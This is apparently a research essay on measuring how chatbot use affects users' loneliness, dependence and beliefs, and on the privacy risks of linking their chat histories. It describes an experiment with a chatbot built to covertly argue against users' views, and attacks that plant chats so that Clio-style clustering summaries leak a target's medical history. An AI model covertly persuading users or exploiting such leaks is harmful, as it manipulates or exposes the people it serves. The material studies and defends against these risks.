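Fang and colleagues asked participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how much longer to chat, so some may have chatted more because they were having a bad month. Average loneliness fell slightly over the trial. Because every participant had a chatbot, the researchers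 can't tell whether the drop was due to the chatbot or the time of year.

Even the comparison of voice with text has two problems, despite random assignment. People with a voice chatbot scored lower on dependence than people with a text one, once the researchers controlled for daily time. But the voices themselves led people to talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day instead of 4, so controlling for time removed part of the voices' effect. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed in the first few days.

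The trial measured emotional dependence as distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. In the disempowerment study's terms, that is an amplifying factor. The trial's closest finding to disempowerment itself was that, among heavier users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavier users who discuss these topics may come to rely on AI for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but they didn't measure either effect.

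Zhao and colleagues had people who already used AI, mostly for practical tasks, stop using it. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also showed chats from other devices. The comparison group gave up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were taking a break and neither would just give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

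Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This difference is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. In written answers, some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe, but 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers detected no effect on emotional state or general well-being. They had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, so the size of the loneliness effect is quite uncertain.

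Two weeks later, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The fourteen-day group also reported more autonomy and competence by then, each by 0.18 standard deviations. Autonomy here means feeling that one's choices are one's own, so it is the experiment's most relevant outcome for disempowerment. But neither the autonomy nor the competence difference was significant when the break ended, and only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up. Also, people acting on a false belief can still feel that a choice is fully their own.

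Other researchers have given people a chatbot and compared them with people who didn't get one. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Fortune (2026) reported on a month-long experiment in which people who typed personal stories to a chatbot enjoyed their task more than the control group enjoyed theirs, but became lonelier and ate more meals alone than that group did.

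Observational panels can run longer, but they make it hard to separate cause from effect, because lonely people may turn to chatbots and chatbots may make people lonely. Folk and Dunn put both possibilities in the title of a 2026 paper, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Zhao and colleagues cite it when they argue that observational studies can't separate the effects of AI from pre-existing differences in people's social lives.

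Loneliness is a matter of well-being and doesn't determine how accurately someone sees their situation. But it could contribute to disempowerment indirectly, if someone sees less of the friends who might have questioned what the assistant told them.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up

Sharma and colleagues argue that seemingly innocuous instances of disempowerment can compound. Velez and colleagues tested a similar idea by building a chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling the user. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

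Of the four experiments, this one has the outcome closest to value judgment distortion, since hidden persuasion could leave people with a political judgment that isn't true to their own values. It could also leave them better informed. The result is good evidence that months of using a slanted chatbot need not change people's minds much.

The covert chatbot experiment is weaker evidence about the forty chats. The chatbot could argue only when users raised the policy, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with an assistant often. The person with the failing relationship brought up the same subject dozens of times. The chatbot also disagreed with its users, whereas reality distortion on Claude mostly grew when the assistant agreed with what users already suspected. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment with a chatbot that agrees with its users.

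How far exposure adds up also depends on how quickly each effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a month after a single persuasive conversation, between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained. Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by *a* points, and a fraction *r* of any accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After *k* conversations, the total shift is

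total shift = *a*(1 − *r*^*k*) / (1 − *r*)

With one conversation a month, *a* = 10 and *r* = 0.4, a year of conversations produces a shift of about 17 points, nearly all of it by the third month, rather than the 120 it would produce if nothing faded. If the same conversations took place every week and the effect faded at a steady rate, *r* would be about 0.81 and the shift would level off at about 52 points. If instead the surviving 40% never faded, twelve monthly conversations would add up to 54 points and the total would keep rising. A single follow-up after a month can't distinguish these two kinds of fading, so researchers have to ask the same people several times.

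Under the formula, the tenth conversation has as much effect as the first, but Kirk and colleagues found that this is wrong for some outcomes. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to make a trait stronger or weaker. They used it to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

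The warmer versions were more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. People nevertheless grew more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Reliance covered wanting to talk problems over with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. It was 7 points higher among people assigned emotional topics than among those assigned political ones after one week, and 10 points higher after four.

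A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. For them, a warm assistant had no detectable effect on the wish for future AI companionship or on the belief that AI is conscious. After a month of conversations, warmer versions raised these by about 6 and 5 points, respectively. The change in belief about consciousness bears on disempowerment as defined, at least if today's AI isn't conscious, because it is a change in a belief about reality and the researchers measured it outside the chat. Rating single conversations might well have missed it. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the version of the assistant within each group, but they didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long groups.

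The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. In 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of dependency formation. This percentage doesn't mean much by itself, because almost every fitted line slopes up or down, and if both slopes were pure noise, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four groups. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

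The same exposure can therefore have a fading effect on one outcome, a growing effect on another and no effect on a third. Over the month, warm assistants had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. In the student experiment, too, negative moods eased right after people chatted with the AI, but PsyPost reports that these brief improvements didn't build into a sense of belonging.

Zhao and colleagues found a hint that effects accumulate over a much longer period. The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the amount of time they spent with AI each day made no difference. Years of use may change habits in ways that daily minutes don't capture. But people who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up late, and researchers can't randomly assign when someone signed up.

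### A panel built for disempowerment

None of these experiments recorded what participants valued or checked whether their decisions were sound. A panel for studying disempowerment could do both, with different questions for each of its three forms:

| Form | At the start | Each month, without AI | Later interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Beliefs about a situation that matters to the person, with predictions that events will settle | New predictions | Which predictions came true |
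| Value judgment distortion | Principles the person wants to live by, and verdicts on a few hard cases | Verdicts on similar cases, with reasons | Whether the person endorses any change |
| Action distortion | Decisions the person wants to keep for themselves | A real decision coming up, and what the person would do | What the person did, and any regret |

Researchers can rarely establish whether a participant's partner is manipulative, but they can check the participant's predictions about what the partner will do. For example, they can ask whether the partner will turn up to the next three events the partner has promised to attend, and then find out. If the participant's predictions about the partner become steadily gloomier but no more accurate, while their predictions about a colleague stay accurate, their view of the partner has probably become distorted.

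Members would also give the researchers access to their conversations, and their answers would help the researchers interpret the logs. Nora brings the assistant a different small decision each time. Her thirty delegations look harmless if she can easily make the monthly decision alone, but more worrying if she leaves it blank and says she would have to ask. The researchers could also check the logs to see whether she had already asked an assistant about the "unaided" decision the night before.

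The researchers could randomly assign half the panel members an assistant that asks for the user's own view before giving a verdict, and give the other half the normal one. Without random assignment, they couldn't tell whether delegating makes people less sure of themselves or whether unsure people delegate more.

### How many people it would need

If 1,000 people have 20 conversations a week for 12 weeks, the panel collects 240,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found on Claude, about 182 of them would show severe reality distortion potential. If these were spread randomly across the panel, about 167 people would have at least one. The number would probably be lower, because conversations of this kind tend to cluster in particular people. If each affected person had ten, about 18 people would be affected, and in principle a single member with 240 conversations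 could account for all 182.

Twenty conversations a week is also a lot, since the people who donated their histories to AI-Wrapped averaged about 11. At that rate, the panel would yield only about 100 severe conversations.

Eighteen people would be enough for some detailed case histories, but too few for much statistical analysis. The estimate that 1.8% of members were affected would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.8%. If half the panel had a safeguard that halved the number affected, the researchers would expect nine affected people in the group without it and four or five in the group with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect, they would need about 2,600 people in each group.

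The panel would be much better at studying milder, more common patterns. For example, it would contain about 2,100 conversations with moderate action distortion potential. Every member would also answer the monthly questions, not just the few with severe conversations. With 400 people left in each group at the end, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in those answers, or somewhat less after adjusting for answers at the start. Detecting an effect as small as the one from eight weeks of covert persuasion would take more than 13,000 people per group without that adjustment.

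Researchers can include more affected people without a huge panel by recruiting more of those who talk to an assistant about relationships or health, where ratings are higher, and then giving each of them less weight in the overall figures.

### Correcting a provider's counts

Even if companies never link their users' conversations for research, a panel can estimate *m*, the average number of severe conversations among people who had any. Researchers need *m* to turn a conversation rate into a user rate.

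Suppose a provider reports that 0.076% of conversations are severe and that users average 60 conversations over 12 weeks. At most 4.6% of users could have had a severe conversation. If the 18 affected people in the panel averaged ten severe conversations each, the estimate falls to about 0.45% of users.

This is much better than knowing only the upper limit, but it depends on only 18 people. If one of them had 60 of the 182 severe conversations, leaving that person out would lower *m* from about 10 to 7 and raise the estimate to 0.64%. The panel's members chat four times as much as this provider's average user, which gives them more chances to have more than one severe conversation, so researchers should estimate *m* separately for light and heavy users. The provider and the panel also have to use the same rating instructions and the same rule for where a conversation ends.

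Interviews can correct a different error, that of treating a rating of potential as a finding of harm. Suppose the interviewers confirm harm in 9 of the 18 flagged people and find it in 10 of the other 982. The flagged count of 18 is then very close to the true count of 19. But half of the flagged people were fine, and a safeguard aimed at flagged users would have missed 10 of the 19 people who needed it. The interviewers can discover this only by talking to many people whose conversations look normal, which is expensive. If they interviewed 200 of the 982, they would expect to find about two of the ten.

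A panel could also help convert weekly figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, into figures for longer periods. If a panel found that four times as many people showed such signs at some point in 12 weeks as in an average week, the 12-week figure would be about 0.6%. But a panel of 1,000 would have only one or two such people in a typical week, so the provider would probably have to help recruit participants. It could invite a random sample of users and a larger share of those its systems had flagged, then tell the researchers each person's chance of being invited so that they could weight the results. Everyone would need to get the same invitation, or the invitation would reveal who had been flagged.

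### Dropout and observation

Studies like these always lose some participants. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished. In the experiment with a break from AI, 80% answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, including 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for staying off AI may explain the gap, since it was $80 for the fourteen-day group and $5.71 for the one-day group.

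Unequal dropout can produce an effect where none exists. If the people who left the fourteen-day group were a quarter of a standard deviation lonelier than those who stayed, and the people who left the one-day group were less lonely by the same amount, the whole difference of 0.10 would disappear. If similar people left both groups, they would have to differ from those who stayed by nearly 0.9 standard deviations to erase the difference, which is hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the analysis to account for dropout, which is reassuring, although weights can correct only for characteristics the researchers measured.

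When a harm is rare, dropout could bias the results more than anything else does. If half of the 18 affected people left the disempowerment panel, along with a fifth of everyone else, the share affected among those remaining would be 1.1% instead of 1.8%. Researchers can limit this bias by asking for separate permission to keep collecting conversations from members who stop answering surveys. They could then at least see those members' chats from before and after the surveys stopped.

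Selection starts at enrollment, before anyone can drop out. To join the experiment with a break from AI, people had to be willing to go without it for $40 a week, which presumably excluded the people most dependent on AI.

People may also change because researchers are watching. Someone who knows that a team will read the transcripts might discuss their worst quarrels with another assistant. A person who writes in January that they want to make their own decisions about their relationship may be more careful to do so in March, so the questions could be a small safeguard. To measure these effects, researchers could question a random part of the panel every month and the rest only at the start and end. They could also compare members' conversations with their chat histories from before they joined.

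Chatting for pay is even further from ordinary use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants were asked to chat for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32, so many probably did little more than the task required, and some did less. The results describe assigned use, and people who turn to an assistant because they can't sleep may respond differently.

Participants' accounts of their own behavior can also be unreliable. Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported using AI a good deal less than the one-day group did. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped for, or cut back on assistants other than ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring attachment. At the end of the study, they offered people extra time to say goodbye to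 their AI, and 44% took it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

### Later uses and withdrawal

A single signature at the start is a weak basis for collecting conversations. Someone who joined a panel while their relationship was going well might not have agreed if they had known what the next five months of chats would contain. Members should be able to pause the collection at any time and to remove a conversation before anyone rates it. Pauses and removals leave the same gaps as in donated histories, but a panel can record when each pause began and ended and how many conversations a member removed.

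Researchers will also think of new uses for the data. A member who lets one university team study delegation has not agreed to let an AI company train a model on the transcripts, or to let another team look for signs of mental illness. The panel could ask for consent to each kind of use separately and contact members again when a new one comes up. Some won't reply, and treating silence as refusal will shrink the sample for later studies. The members who drop out will probably differ from those who remain in how their lives have gone since they first consented.

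Researchers who can read conversations as they happen have a duty that those working with old logs mostly avoid. If a member writes about suicide, someone has to respond. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare continuously for similar reasons. Stepping in will change the trajectories the study is meant to observe, so the researchers need to record when they did it and accept that the worst outcomes may be missing from their results.

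European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, though this doesn't undo what researchers lawfully did before. A panel can delete a member's transcripts and answers and leave them out of future analyses. It can't remove them from a published average, or easily from a model trained on the data, and members should know this before they join. With only 18 affected people, one withdrawal could visibly change a published figure, and comparing the old and new versions might reveal something about the person who left.

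## How a linked history can identify a person

A chat history can point to one person without containing a name. Suppose that six of the forty chats about the failing relationship each mention one ordinary detail: a job in health care, a stepchild, a food allergy, an evening class, a rented house and a parent in a nursing home. Suppose also that each detail is true of 1 person in 10 and that the details are independent of one another. If the service has 100 million users, someone who reads one of those chats alone knows only that the writer is among about 10 million people. Someone who knows that all six came from the same person can multiply the proportions:

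0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That is 1 person in a million, or about 100 of the users. Three more details like these would usually leave only one user.

Without the link, each chat would still leave 10 million candidates, because nothing would show that the health care worker and the stepparent are the same person. Linking the chats lets a reader combine the facts already in them, and each fact then cuts the number of candidates by a factor of ten.

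Real details differ in how much they narrow the set of candidates. Some overlap with what is already known. If half of health care workers worked nights, learning that a health care worker has night shifts would only halve the remaining candidates. A rare detail, such as an unusual illness, narrows the set as much as several common ones. Dates can also identify a person. There are more than 10^36 ways to choose forty days out of five months, so even a list of the days on which someone chatted, without any text, would almost certainly be unique.

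Software that removes names would leave all six details in place. A privacy check that examines one summary at a time would probably pass all six summaries, since none of them identifies anyone alone. Tamkin and colleagues found a low rate of private information in Clio's summaries, but each summary covered one conversation, so we can't infer from that rate how many people someone could identify by reading forty linked summaries together.

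In 2006, AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches, as OpenAI (2025) reminded the court in its legal dispute with the newspaper. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) cites later research showing that sparse, distinctive records of behavior can identify people even after someone has deliberately altered the data.

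### Three European tests for anonymity

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that wants to publish research on its users has good reason to learn what counts as anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on this, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft contains the three tests that Anthropic now applies to the data it releases. The public could comment until 30 October, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

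Data fail the isolation test if they contain a combination of details that only one person has. They fail the linkage test if someone can match a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very probably concerns the same person. They fail the inference test if someone can use them to draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that general knowledge wouldn't support. "Green is a popular colour" passes this test because, although someone might guess from it that Connor likes green, the guess doesn't depend on any information about Connor.

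Researchers can check for this dependence by producing the results twice, with and without the person's data, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison and sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the results.

The EDPB defines a "record" as all the values in a dataset that are known to relate to the same individual, even if they fill several rows. Linking one user's forty summaries therefore turns forty small records into one large record. The EDPB notes that the more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

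| Test | Summary of one chat | Linked history of forty chats | Table of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Passes if many people had a similar chat | Almost certainly fails | Passes unless a total describes one person |
| Linkage | Usually passes | Probably fails, because there is so much to match | Usually passes, because it has no individual records |
| Inference | Passes unless it includes a telling detail | Probably fails | Can fail if someone can subtract one total from another |

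A summary such as "The user asked for help writing a message to a partner about separating" could describe thousands of people. The EDPB's example of linked data is an app that records its users' locations. One position reveals little about a user, but a full day of positions shows where the person sleeps and works. Chats about a commute, a school and an apartment viewing could combine in the same way.

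Totals are safer but can still reveal something about one person. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined salaries of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form one team and earn €480,000 between them. Anyone who has both documents knows that the sixth earns €70,000. A total can also expose a whole group. If every member of a small team gives the manager a low score, the manager knows what each of them answered.

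Data that fails a test can still be anonymous. The list of forty dates is unique, but it would identify the person only to someone who already knew when that person had been chatting. The EDPB therefore asks who is likely to obtain the data and what else they know, so the same file can be anonymous to one reader and personal data to another.

The most dangerous reader of the forty chats may be the user's partner, who remembers the dates of the quarrels and still has the messages that the assistant drafted. The partner would only need to confirm a guess about one person, rather than search 100 million users as a stranger would. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes partners, friends and colleagues, as well as journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals.

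Other parts of the EDPB's draft would also make it hard to share linked histories as anonymous data. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, and the people a study of disempowerment most needs to include are likely to have the most unusual histories. The EDPB also does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban, so a research team's signed promise wouldn't be enough without technical protection. It expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, so a history that is safe to share today might not stay safe.

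### What Anthropic's pilot tested

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the results of the pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use Claude. Each team designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and received only totals and descriptions of clusters. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it.

In the appendix, Anthropic describes the attacker it wants to withstand as an outsider who has all the published results, knows how the tool works, can use anything on the public web and has access to the most capable AI models. The attacker might try to show that a particular person discussed something with Claude, learn a sensitive fact about someone, expose the members of a small group or uncover an organization's plans.

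An attack can succeed even if it leaves more than one candidate. Anthropic considers it much more serious to narrow a cluster to twenty real people when the cluster is about ending a relationship than when it is about swimming. By that standard, the six details in the example, which leave about 100 candidates, are already uncomfortably close to a disclosure.

Anthropic gave this threat model and the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available, to try to identify users. The team couldn't identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained distinctive wording from the tool. This exposed no person or organization, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster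 substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording.

The audit is good evidence that the published clusters don't readily identify people. Two weeks of failed attempts can't prove that nobody will ever succeed, and the result doesn't extend to linked histories, which the pilot didn't contain.

Anthropic argues that an attacker would gain little by comparing its studies, because each one draws a separate random sample from its own period. Even if the same person's chats appeared in two studies, the results would contain nothing to connect them. Anthropic has also promised to think again before supporting longitudinal research or running several studies on one sample.

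Longitudinal research would need that review, because even totals become revealing when they describe paths over time. Suppose a table sorts a million users by the main topic of their chats in each of five months, with ten possible topics. In any one month, each topic would average 100,000 users. Over five months there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible paths, averaging ten users each. Popular paths would have many more users, and many others would have one or none. If the company published only paths with at least 50 users, it would drop most of the unusual ones, which could easily include a gradual slide into dependence.

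### Leaks through summaries

*CLIOPATRA*, an academic study, tested harsher conditions than the Imperial team did. In its scenario, an attacker plants specially written chats, hoping Clio will group them with a target's chat and reveal what it contains. The researchers ran a copy of Clio on their own machines and mixed invented medical chats, which served as targets, with real conversations from WildChat. An attacker who knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom could learn the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the total number of chats grew. The automated privacy check, which had approved every cluster in Anthropic's own 2024 test, missed major leaks.

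Anthropic replies that such an attack would be possible but wildly impractical on the real system. It announces the sampling period only after a study is over, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a cluster and pass both automated and human review.

Sampling is a serious obstacle for an attacker. If a study draws 1 in 1,000 conversations, an attacker who wants 50 planted chats in the sample has to submit about 50,000. The target's own chat still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, and the attacker cannot raise that chance.

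*CLIOPATRA* counters that malicious actors reportedly already send chats in such volumes. It also argues that the pilot creates new insiders, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. According to the paper, neither the audit nor the threat model deals with these insiders adequately. Anthropic does consider malicious researchers, but mainly those who try to slip a harmful question into a study.

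Anthropic's reply seems the stronger argument for one-off studies of random conversations, but it would be much weaker for a panel. Panel members know they are taking part and may tell a partner or friend, all their chats are in the data, and the study continues for months. Someone who wanted to learn about one member would not have to guess when to act or hope the right chat had been sampled.

Mehta studied accidental leaks. He planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped the conversations and produced a summary of each group. When the summaries quoted an example conversation, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and removing text that looked like an identifier eliminated the leaks, but also reduced the number of published groups from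 54 to 32.

Neither the 50 nor the zero applies directly to Anthropic's tool. As a stress test, Mehta chose summaries that quote users, whereas Anthropic's tool is designed to describe a cluster in general terms. The zero also depended on the software that removed identifiers knowing what the planted strings looked like. It would have missed identifying descriptions.

Mehta's minimum also counts conversations rather than people, so one person's forty chats about the failing relationship could meet it, and the published summary would describe only that person's life. Any study of linked histories would also need to require a minimum number of accounts, as Anthropic's tool does.

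### Breaches and court orders

Careful publication protects people only from readers of the published results. The company still holds the chats, and thieves or courts may obtain them. In its example of a research institute with strong security, the EDPB still counts hackers, accidental recipients and judicial authorities among those who might obtain the data.

Linking chats for research adds risk even if a company already stores them under account names, because the research file would be easier to exploit than the raw chats. A thief who stole the results of a disempowerment study might get a list of the users who had become most dependent, without having to search their chats for something damaging. A research copy could also remain after users deleted the original chats from their accounts.

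OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times shows that courts can require companies to disclose chats. The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had used its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. The newspaper's lawyers wanted to search chat logs for copied articles, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's output, and that removing identifying details doesn't guarantee anonymity.

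*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein found that the magistrate had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He cited the limited sample size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order.

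In March, the magistrate ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, as published by the AI-lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), requires the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy in those logs too. Together, the orders cover 108 million conversations, almost all from people not involved in the dispute.

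*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported in July that the news organizations had accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, including chat logs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, at the start of November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

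Anthropic faced a similar demand in a lawsuit by music publishers. A California court required it to hand over a sample of 5 million records, although OpenAI says Anthropic had offered the whole sample voluntarily.

If a court ordered a company to hand over a linked research file, opposing lawyers could receive users' whole histories instead of scattered chats. Deleting the links as soon as a study ends would protect users, but a court can block the deletion. For several months in 2025, OpenAI was under an order to keep consumer chats indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives 26 September 2025 as the date that obligation ended. The safest option is never to store the links. The company could calculate a few values for each user, add them to a total and immediately discard the individual values.

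### Enforcement and protection

Research links could also reach the company's own enforcement staff. When Anthropic's research tool finds violations of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The data don't name accounts, but safety staff have their own means of tracing a pattern to the people behind it, so a research finding could lead to an investigation and closed accounts.

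Linked histories would make that path much shorter, because a single lookup could match a user's score to an account. Suppose the person in the example admits in the fourteenth chat to reading the partner's email. A panel member might reasonably expect researchers to treat this as a fact about a troubled relationship, not as grounds for a warning. Mehta warns that people may stop asking assistants about domestic violence or mental health if they fear exposure, and the study would then lose the conversations it most needs. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping the links on a separate system and promising in advance not to use them for enforcement, except perhaps when someone's life is in danger.

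There is also a good argument for letting a company act on what it learns about individual users. If an assistant has been helping someone form a false belief for five months, it seems perverse for the company to study the pattern without trying to help that person. Current safeguards may well miss such cases. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has described protections in development under which only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, could reach human reviewers, and none of the forty chats would meet that standard.

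Linking could also make detection more accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in sustained trouble, and that a detector applied to one week of chats catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who need help and 9,990 who don't. Linking the weeks would let the company act only on people flagged three weeks in a row. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, this rule would catch 729 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about one other person. In practice, false alarms tend to recur in the same people, so the improvement would be smaller.

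Software could do the detection for this purpose without a research file or a human reader. It could keep a running score within the user's own account and use it only to change how the assistant responds, for example by prompting it to ask what the partner's side of the story might be. Users could see the score, reset it or turn the feature off. The company could evaluate the safeguard by publishing totals, without giving anyone a list of the people it helped.

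Even this kind of help could expose someone. If the person in the example shares a computer with the partner, the partner could see a message that mentions months of chats about leaving and learn of the plan before the person has found an apartment.

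## Publishing counts by user with a formal privacy guarantee

A company can count how many users changed in some way without sharing their linked histories. In user-level aggregation, the company reduces each user's history to a few values and publishes only totals across users. If it also adds random noise to the totals, it can prove a limit on how much the published totals reveal about any one person.

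### From forty chats to one number

To study growing reliance, a provider might follow these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users and take all their conversations from the study period.
2. Have a model rate each conversation on the provider's own servers.
3. Reduce each user's ratings to values that the researchers defined in advance, such as "reliance rose over three months".
4. Apply a contribution cap, a fixed limit on how much one user can add to a total.
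5. Add up the values across users.
6. Add random noise to each total.
7. Drop any total that is too small once it includes the noise.
8. Publish the remaining totals and delete the values for individual users.

The forty chats about the failing relationship would become forty ratings, then a single "yes", and finally a 1 in a count of perhaps 150 people.

The third step requires most of the scientific judgment. "Rose" could mean that a user's average reliance rating was at least one level higher in the third month than in the first, with at least five conversations in each month. Researchers could also sort every user into exactly one trajectory type: rising, falling, steady, brief, no sign of reliance, or too few conversations to tell. The values should also include the number of areas of life in which a user delegated decisions, to distinguish users like Nora and Pete.

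Researchers have to settle these definitions without looking at the histories they will count, because a definition fitted to particular users could reveal something about them. They could test drafts on donated histories instead. The provider also has to add the noise before checking for small totals. If it used the exact counts to drop totals below 50, someone who already knew of 49 people in a group could learn whether a fiftieth person belonged to it from whether the total was published.

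### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two versions of a study, one with a protected unit's data and one without. The unit could be a conversation or a user. For any set of possible results, the probabilities must satisfy

P(result with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the unit) + δ

and the same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one unit's data can change the probability of a result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions and can be zero.

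Suppose the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is one of the people in a published count. If δ is zero, seeing the count can raise that suspicion only so far:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Suspicion rises from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and the actual leak is often smaller. The limit holds whatever else the partner knows, including every other user's value. It also holds against an attacker who plants chats, as in *CLIOPATRA*.

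A minimum group size gives no such limit. Hicke and Tomlinson published only figures that combined more than 200 Copilot users, but subtracting one total from another can expose one person even when the totals are that large.

The standard way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero. Its probability falls by a factor of e for every *b* further from zero, where *b* is the scale of the noise. Adding one person to the count shifts all the possible results by one, which changes the probability of each by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). Setting *b* to 1/ε therefore gives the guarantee. If one user could change a total by as much as *B*, the scale must be *B*/ε.

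The definition implies that if a provider publishes several results about the same people, the values of ε add up. It also implies that nobody can weaken the guarantee by analyzing the published figures further.

### One conversation or a whole history

Existing tools mostly protect single conversations, which is a much weaker guarantee than protecting a user. With a guarantee of ε per conversation, removing one conversation from the data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. Removing all *k* of a user's conversations can change it by a factor of up to e^(*k*ε), so the guarantee for the user weakens to *k*ε.

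With forty chats and an ε of 1, that factor is more than 200 quadrillion. People who donated their histories to AI-Wrapped averaged 591 conversations in a year, and at that number the factor has 257 digits, which is no protection in practice. If δ isn't zero, the guarantee can fail with fewer conversations. With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, it places no limit on what the results could reveal about someone with 15 conversations.

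The problem can matter in practice. If all forty chats landed in one cluster, they would add 40 to its count. Since 95% of the time noise of scale 1 falls between -3 and 3, it wouldn't hide the forty chats from someone who knew roughly how many other chats the cluster contained.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) describes a tool from researchers at Google that provides this kind of protection for conversations. Urania works much like Clio but adds noise at each stage where the data could leak. It groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each cluster's description from only the most common keywords. In Clio, the model writes descriptions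 from summaries of individual conversations.

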